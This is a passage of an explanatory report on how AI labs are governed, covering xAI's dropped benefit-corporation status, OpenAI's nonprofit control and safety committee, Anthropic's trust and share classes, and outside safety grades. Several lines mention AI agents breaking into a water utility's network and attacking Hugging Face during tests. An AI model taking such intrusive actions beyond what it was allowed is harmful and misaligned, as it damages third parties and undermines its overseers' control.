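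Outsiders did not check either. On 5 May 2025 Fortune (2025) named xAI and Anthropic as AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs, and Project Liberty's newsletter repeated the claim about xAI eight days later. In July the Future of Life Institute (2025) still cited the old article about xAI's benefit status as a source for its index. The change became widely known in August, fifteen months after it happened, when the legal advocacy group LASST and CNBC reported it. Anyone could have discovered it earlier by ordering xAI's charter from the state, but few people think to check whether a company still has the legal form it announced.

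SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion. Because xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, its directors did not have to weigh the sale against any stated public benefit. Nevada law still allowed them to consider the interests of society, as it does for the directors of any corporation.

Delaware has also made it easier to give up PBC status. Until legislators repealed the requirement in 2020, its PBC law required a special vote for certain charter amendments and mergers, which a handbook shared by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) gives as two-thirds. A PBC can now give up the status as it would make most other changes to its charter, with the approval of the board and a majority of the voting shares, unless its charter sets a higher bar. A founder who holds most of the votes and has the board's support can therefore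 do so at any time. However, securities rules would require a listed company such as Anthropic to disclose the change.

### What a stronger charter could add

McDonnell and Rozenshtein, law professors at the University of Minnesota, think PBC status does very little by itself. They argue that a company can use the public interest as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that its statement of purpose, directors' duties and disclosures will do little to stop it. They described PBC status without nonprofit control, a plan OpenAI was then considering, as a "fig leaf". They think the important question is who chooses the directors, which PBC law leaves to shareholders.

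Simmerman and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, see the wide protection for directors as an advantage because it gives a board flexibility to pursue its mission. That is a good reason for a careful board to want PBC status, but the same flexibility protects a board that considers safety briefly and then does what it would have done anyway. The Future of Life Institute therefore overstates the effect of PBC status when it calls it a binding constraint that can override short-term financial pressure. The duty to balance is binding, but a board can comply with it and still give in to that pressure.

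A lab could make a firmer commitment in its certificate of incorporation. Section 366 lets a PBC commit to reporting more than once every two years, publishing its reports and having an outside body certify its progress. Under section 365, the certificate can also provide that a failure to balance the required interests counts as disloyalty or bad faith even when a director has no conflict of interest. Directors could then have to pay damages themselves, which might deter some good candidates from serving. A lab could also require a two-thirds vote to give up its PBC status, as Delaware law once did. Outsiders can obtain the certificate from the state, and these terms would be more informative than PBC status alone.

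## How much control does OpenAI's nonprofit have?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, can remove any of them, and can stop the release of a model on safety grounds. Its control is weaker in practice, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board and its wealth depends on the company's value. OpenAI's nonprofit board has removed the chief executive only once, in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

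### A nonprofit with a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk gave it $38 million in seed funding and left the board in 2018, after his co-founders rejected his proposal to take control, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

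In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research, but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, and its directors had to put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

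The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. Investors did not elect them, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board. Some investors considered suing, but the employees had far more leverage. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter three days after voting to remove Altman.

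Many employees also stood to lose money. Investors had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. An employee who had expected to sell $1 million of shares that winter had a strong reason to want Altman back. This doesn't show that money was the main motive for signing the letter, since many employees also admired Altman or distrusted directors who would not explain themselves.

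Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave credible. Employees who quit in protest normally have to find new jobs one by one and give up their work. Microsoft could hire them together, already had a licence to OpenAI's models, and owned the computers OpenAI used to train them. If the directors had refused, they might have kept legal control of a company with a few dozen employees while the rest built similar models at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

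Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

One defence of nonprofit control is that the directors failed because they explained themselves badly. They gave Microsoft and the staff almost no warning and no evidence, so employees had little reason to take their side. A review that OpenAI commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale after Altman's return partly supports this. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, had not expected to destabilise the company, and had not acted out of concern about product safety.

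A better explanation of Altman's removal might have persuaded some employees, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or saved the share sale. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, later wrote in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Still, employees might react differently if a board delayed one dangerous model and showed them the test results, because they would keep their chief executive and probably their share sale.

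### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run the business without the nonprofit's oversight. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. Its nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California, and both states supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI was also under time pressure, because half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

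Opposition grew in April 2025, when a group of nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation said that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets (TechRepublic, *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). Former OpenAI employees and legal advocates campaigned separately under the name Not For Private Gain. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI still told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofits' petition contained "serious misconceptions" (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

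Jennings's office says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. The claim is plausible because they could have challenged the deal in court, though officials have an incentive to take credit.

The May plan still had a large gap. Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission ahead of investors. The attorneys general partly closed that gap before 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, the exchange of its old ownership interests for ordinary shares. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

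| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the terms they negotiated |
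| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, based on press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

The nonprofit also lost a special role over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it. The new agreement dropped that exclusion.

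### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of stock, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors as long as it holds this stock, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors.

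Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only with a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If votes follow shares and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to support it, so it could not pass without Microsoft. Even if a removal passed, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

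A more serious weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The Foundation has since announced that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY have joined both boards. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board. If nobody has left, the Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them serve on both boards.

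A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so at least four people who also sit on the company's board would have to vote for any removal. They would be judging close colleagues, often over decisions they had helped to make.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and the business advance together. Separate boards could end up in deadlock, and Foundation directors learn a lot about the company by helping to run it. But Not For Private Gain points out that if directors on both boards become loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them is effectively meaningless. That power would then mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

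The attorneys general required some separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment meets that condition. California requires one "current" Foundation director, besides the safety committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. This could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, so it is unclear whether appointing Christiano was enough. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training in their separate duties, though the company's compliance chief helps teach it.

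### What the Safety and Security Committee can halt

The nonprofit has its most direct power over a dangerous model through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024), but he left that September. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. He has no seat on the company's board but may attend all its meetings, and he must receive the same information as its directors.

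The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow the release. So it could stop the launch of the model that broke into a water utility's network if the true test result reached it, but OpenAI's whistleblowing policy does not guarantee that the result would.

When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests, such as losses from a delay. This is much stricter than a PBC's ordinary duty to balance its mission against shareholders' interests.

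The rule applies only to decisions about safety and security, which clearly include whether to launch a model that can attack a power grid. It is less clear whether the rule covers, for example, the safety team's budget. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying.

Outsiders also don't know the full extent of the committee's powers. A September 2024 board resolution sets them out, but it was not public when Not For Private Gain reviewed the terms. California's memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and oversight of how the company develops and releases models. The memorandum does not expressly authorize the committee to halt training or internal tests, which could matter a great deal because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

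Even broad powers take time and expertise to use. *Not For Private Gain* questions whether part-time directors can oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. Christiano brings expertise in AI safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, which is difficult with a committee whose decisions are mostly private.

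### What the attorneys general can enforce

California's memorandum is binding. Neither side can end it alone, and Bonta can take disputes over it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum requires the company to have a majority of independent directors and to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, which Delaware's PBC law does not require. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter.

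The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights, including its sole right to appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a change. He cannot veto it, but three weeks may be long enough to ask a court to intervene.

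The attorneys general can also sue a nonprofit's directors for betraying its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain says they could, in principle, act if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This is an advantage over PBC status alone, which only shareholders can enforce. California showed it was willing to take OpenAI to court when it sued the company over its safeguards in November 2026.

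But a lawsuit over a release would probably come too late to prevent harm. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to notify Bonta before it launches a model. Even with good information, he might struggle to prove that directors had acted for money rather than misjudged the danger.

The agreement also leaves some important decisions to the people it is supposed to restrain. The company's board decides which of its own members are independent. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock altogether, though this would probably count as a change of control and require notice.

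### A charity with a stake in the company

OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025. The company was valued at $852 billion by June 2026, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* reports that a funding round under discussion that November could raise its valuation above $1.4 trillion. At $1.4 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $364 billion, though the Foundation's share has probably shrunk as OpenAI sold new shares to investors.

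The Foundation has pledged $25 billion to work on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. How much more it can give depends largely on OpenAI's success. The recapitalisation made the Foundation much richer, but it also means the Foundation would lose more if caution lowered OpenAI's value. If a three-month delay reduced the company's October 2025 value by 2%, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion on paper. Under the old structure, with a stake of about 2%, it would have lost around $200 million, leaving aside its claim to profits above the caps.

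The directors do not own the Foundation's shares, so they would not lose this money themselves. But a conscientious director may find the loss harder to ignore because the money is not theirs and could have paid for medical research.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. The price would have to rise about 17% a year to reach that level, and a single three-month delay would probably make little difference. The warrant is a greater concern if directors believe a short delay would let a competitor take the market permanently. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive.

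Some critics think the Foundation got too small a stake. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have given it more than half of the company. That would have given the Foundation more money for charity and more votes, but every delay would also have cost it twice as much.

The main reply to concerns about this conflict is that the directors still have a duty to the mission. California's memorandum requires the Foundation's directors to act in support of the mission. The ban on considering stockholders' financial interests also covers the Foundation's own interests, since it is a stockholder. A committee member who approved a dangerous model to protect the grant budget would be breaking the rules, and an attorney general could sue.

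This works well against a director who knowingly puts money first, but less well against one who sincerely believes that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful competitors to fulfil its mission, and that staying ahead requires revenue. She could approve a risky launch for commercial reasons and describe each one as serving the mission.

The Foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling its ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep its right to appoint directors, which depends on the Class N stock. It would have fewer votes to stop other shareholders from removing a director, but those shareholders could still remove only a third of the board each year.

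### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found, after less than two hours of deliberation, that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years for his claim of breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier.

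The jury's verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that the verdict form told jurors not to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust once they found that the claim was late. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, and it did not endorse the company's present structure.

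Musk promised to appeal the charity ruling, but a party usually has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. The case still includes competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI, so he asked the judge to make the charity ruling final early. According to Mondaq's account from October, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge has expressed doubts about the remaining claims and appointed a mediator in July. There appears to be no more recent news on the charity claims as of early December 2026. xAI has filed an appeal, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

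### Plans for a share listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a share listing. The company said that it had not settled the timing and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In November Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*).

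After a stock market listing, the Foundation would keep its Class N powers unless it agreed to change them, and it would have to notify Bonta first. But a listing would make the financial cost of using those powers more visible. If the safety committee halted a major release, the share price might fall within minutes, and investors, employees and the Foundation's own grant-makers could all see how much they had lost.

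A public listing could also change the employees' position. In November 2023, many of them were waiting for a single share sale that the board's decision put at risk. Employees of a listed company can usually sell some of their vested shares several times a year, so those who had already sold would have less reason to revolt over a delay, unless most of their wealth was still in OpenAI stock.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to the Foundation's powers ahead of a listing by early December 2026.

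## How much control does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, though the founders may have a say in choosing one of those directors. It can also remove the directors it elects. It cannot stop a release or dismiss the chief executive by itself, and the founders can overrule it if enough employees join them.

### The design of 2023

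Anthropic created the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which means the trustees serve a stated aim rather than particular people. The aim matches the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic wanted five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. Its board picked the first five, and the trustees have since elected new members to one-year terms.

The trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value and serves only to elect and remove certain directors. At first the trust could elect a minority of the board, but its share was to grow to a majority as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic called the design an experiment, and the gradual increase let the company find mistakes while their consequences were still small.

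The trustees also receive advance notice of some major actions. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice doesn't let the trustees veto a plan, so if they dislike one, they have to rely on their directors to vote against it.

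In case the experiment went wrong, Anthropic allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats, because Anthropic expected to have more experience by then and less need to make changes.

### The secret thresholds

Anthropic did not publish the size of these supermajorities, and critics soon argued that the trust might be powerless. A few big investors could abolish the trust the first time it cost them money if 60% of the votes were enough, but almost nobody could if the threshold were 95%. Amazon and Google were already large investors, and critics could not tell how close these and other profit-minded shareholders came to the threshold.

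Anthropic mainly repeated its original argument that an untested design needs a way to be corrected. This is a fair reason to have a failsafe, but not to hide the numbers. Critics later learned some of the thresholds from the certificate of incorporation, but they still did not know how much voting stock each investor held.

In October 2026, loops read an updated certificate and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The certificate also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement, which might commit the trust to appointing directors in a particular way.

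Outsiders also asked who could sue the trustees. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust, as could stockholders who had owned enough of its equity for long enough. The trustees may one day have to oppose both the company and these stockholders. Anthropic named no public official with a similar role, whereas California's attorney general can sue over the OpenAI Foundation's conduct.

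### Five classes of stock

Anthropic made its listing plans public on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's governance as "novel" and sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
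| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | The election and removal of Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |

Amazon and Google each had a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Thezvi reports that both companies hold Class N stock, which gives them no vote on general matters. This partly addresses the old worry about their influence over Anthropic.

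The founders' Class F share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's seven drafts of the filing and finds that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders previously had no extra voting power.

The Class F share's voting weight adjusts automatically. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the founders' company still has 50.1% of the votes, and the remaining 49.9% is spread across more shares. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on the holdings Financial Express lists, so together they can cast well over half of all votes.

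A majority of the seven founders normally decides how to use the Class F share. Any four of them can therefore control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, Libnanews' *Anthropic* says the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split evenly, a proposal with 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes, so public investors would decide the matter.

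The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The final terms were 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion, with an option for the underwriting banks to buy up to 147 million more (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Six technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private placement. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

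### Who fills the seven seats

Before the listing, common shareholders elected directors to two of Anthropic's seven board seats, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei. Preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust could elect the other four directors but had filled only three of those seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

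The trust was entitled to a majority of the board, but its fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. If its three directors disagreed with the other three, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty in early October, when loops urged the trust to fill it.

Since the listing, the board seats outside the trust's control (those not in Class T) have gone to a general shareholder vote, so the founders can fill all of them.

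Accounts differ on how many of Anthropic's seven directors the trust elects. The Tech Portal and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) say four. Other coverage says the trust elects three and only nominates a seventh, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

The wording on the cover of the filing fits both accounts. Anthropic says the Class T directors will make up a majority of the board, which means at least four of the seven seats. But it says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them, which leaves room for an exception. Thezvi, who read the full filing closely, also describes one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than the others. Most likely, there are four Class T seats, and the trust can fill three freely but faces a condition on the fourth.

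Such a condition would greatly weaken the trust's control. If the trust chooses four directors freely, they can outvote the founders' directors four to three, but if it chooses only three freely, it needs the vote of a fourth whom the founders have accepted. The founders could not put an ally in that seat unless the trust nominated one, but they could reject anyone they expected to oppose them.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company bases this status on the trust's power to elect most of the board. If so, the trust's voting power lets Anthropic put founders on a nominating committee.

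### A dispute over a release

Suppose the evaluator's true result of 6 break-ins in 20 attempts reaches the board a week before the launch. The trustees want to wait three months. The founders think their safeguards are good enough, and their three directors vote to go ahead.

If all four Class T directors prefer to wait, they can stop the launch by four votes to three. They could also dismiss a chief executive who ignored them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust itself has no such power because it can act only by electing and removing directors. Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only if its directors agree with it.

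They may well disagree. Suppose one of them reads the same test log and decides that 6 out of 20 is tolerable. The vote is now four to three for the launch. The trustees can't order him to change his mind, since a director must use his own judgement on behalf of the company. They can remove him, but the board would then be tied three to three and unable to pass a motion to delay. Management would therefore go ahead as planned, even if the chief executive had no casting vote.

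To win, the trustees need a replacement within the week. They had not filled the last vacancy after more than four months, though they would presumably move faster in an emergency. If the empty seat is the one with the condition, the founders could reject the new candidate and launch the model while the seat is still empty.

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove a Class T director, but they could pressure the trustees by threatening to resign. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions the revolt by OpenAI's employees and investors that brought Sam Altman back. Anthropic's trustees would have to expect a similar revolt if several founders resigned at once, and they might fear that the company would be less careful without those founders.

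A walkout could also end the founders' special voting power, because the Class F share eventually lapses if fewer than three of them remain. If five founders resigned together, the share would lapse about a year and a half later. That is a deterrent if they care about long-term control, but the lapse would come much too late to affect the launch.

### How the founders and employees can overrule the trust

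On thezvi's reading, the founders would need the support of employees, who vote through their Class E stock. The "limited matters" on which that stock votes presumably include changes to the trust. The employees are insiders, whereas the critics of the 2023 clause most feared outside investors.

Employees have unequal votes because, according to thezvi, their Class E stock depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who pledged 100,000 shares would have about ten times the votes of a colleague who pledged 10,000, and an employee who pledged none would have few or no votes. Early employees, who usually received the most equity, could pledge the most and probably have the most influence.

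Shareholders who give away much of their wealth may care more than most about the company's mission, and they keep less of any gain from an early launch. But their charities also receive more when the share price rises, much as the OpenAI Foundation's grant budget grows with OpenAI's value. And many early employees joined because they admired the founders, so they may not want to take the trust's side against them.

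The majority each group needs matters as much as who may vote. If half of the Class E votes were enough, the founders might need to persuade only a few hundred people who already work for them. If 85% were required, a fairly small group of worried safety researchers could protect the trust. Libnanews notes only that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. The required majorities are worth checking before the number of board seats when deciding whether to rely on the trust.

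This route also ends when the Class F share lapses, because the Class E stock lapses with it. The trust would then keep its seats, Class A shareholders would elect the other directors, and the founders would have no special votes. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But the Class F share has no fixed end date, and founders who stay could keep it for decades. Thezvi thinks it will probably outlast the period in which Anthropic expects AI to become dramatically more powerful, in which case the trust would be at its strongest only after the most dangerous decisions had been made.

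### The trustees

The trust had four members and one vacancy in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

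Anthropic says in its filing that the trust should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Stubbs probably has the closest technical background. He uses AI tools in his research, has written about whether AI-assisted results can be reproduced, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence.

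The trust used to have more of this expertise. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 for a government post.

Another trustee, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he acted improperly as a trustee. Still, trustees are meant to gain nothing from the company's success, and one who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Banning trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave the trust would remove most of that incentive, although it might deter some candidates.

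The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society, so they presumably get a fair amount of information from management. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether the trustees have their own staff or budget. Its public whistleblowing procedure sends reports to an executive, not to the trustees. An evaluator who found a false test result could write to Shah, but she would have no assurance that the policy protected her for doing so.

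### Protection from the market, or founder control?

Anthropic argues that the structure protects its mission from investors who want quick returns. The founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of that mission, according to an early copy of the filing quoted by The Straits Times. Without the Class F share, public shareholders would elect three of the seven directors, and a rival or an activist fund could buy enough stock to influence those elections. Anthropic tells investors that the structure makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder. This protection is useful to a board that may have to give up billions of dollars by delaying a model.

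On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to "business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The founders have enough votes to keep that promise even if every other shareholder objects, which also means shareholders can't punish them for breaking it. That year, Anthropic had already weakened an earlier pledge to pause. Thezvi's reading of the prospectus is less encouraging. He finds that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic plans to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

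Critics object that the structure entrenches the founders in the name of safety. Kahn reports their complaint that the founders' votes and the trust together leave public shareholders with little say over strategy. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote or an ordinary director's election "regardless of how they vote". The founders do not have to own a minimum amount of stock to keep their 50.1%. If the founders turned out to be careless, outside shareholders could sell their shares or sue, but could not vote them out.

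*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also cites The New York Times as a precedent, because a family trust elects most of its board. The comparison with Zuckerberg is a little unfair to Anthropic, because he can outvote Meta's other shareholders on his own, while Dario Amodei needs the support of three other founders. One of the other founders is his sister, though, and all seven have worked closely together since they left OpenAI. The comparison with The New York Times is imperfect too, because the family that has protected the paper's independence for generations also owns a valuable stake in the company, which Anthropic's trustees do not.

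The entrenchment objection applies to the Class F share but mostly not to the trust, which gives the founders no power unless the trustees defer to them. The founders' late addition to the filing weakened the trust's position, however. Under the first draft, no single group outside the trust had a guaranteed majority of the general vote. Now the founders do, and they also run the company day to day and employ the people whose votes could help them overrule the trustees.

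Thezvi has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees choose directors and replace them when necessary. Someone who has led the Federal Reserve or a large health charity may be better at this than a machine-learning researcher, and less afraid of confronting a famous chief executive. But trustees also have to recognise when directors are making a mistake about safety. If Anthropic's managers told them that 6 break-ins out of 20 was no cause for alarm, they would need the technical knowledge to question that, or independent experts who could. The trustees could start by giving the vacant fifth place to an AI safety researcher.

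## How do outsiders grade a lab on these two criteria?

The most detailed outside grades come from the Future of Life Institute. Its AI Safety Index of July 2026 gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability and no other company better than a C. The Institute bases its grades largely on what companies publish or tell it. The evidence for that edition stops on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's share listing and OpenAI's October dismissals, and no later edition seems to have appeared by early December. Other assessors examine narrower questions, such as whether a lab has published its whistleblowing policy.

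### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Institute's staff begin by collecting company documents, press investigations and other public evidence. In April 2026 they also sent nine companies a survey of about 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

The staff then sort the evidence into grading sheets for a panel of seven reviewers. Six are academics, and the seventh founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The governance sheet has four indicators:

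- company structure, meaning whether ownership and directors' duties let the company put safety ahead of short-term profit
- policy transparency, meaning how much of the whistleblowing policy outsiders can read
- policy quality, which the staff score from 0 to 10 on 29 separate items
- reporting culture, which covers known cases of retaliation, gag clauses, leaks and resignations over safety

Each reviewer who grades the domain gives a company one letter grade covering all four indicators. An A means clear and enforceable accountability at every level, and an F means no credible framework. The Institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F) and averages them.

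The Future of Life Institute averages six domain scores to get a company's overall score, so governance counts for a sixth. If xAI had earned a B for governance instead of an F, its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to about 1.15. That would probably have earned it a D, since the institute gave Ds for scores between 1.02 and 1.17 in December 2025.

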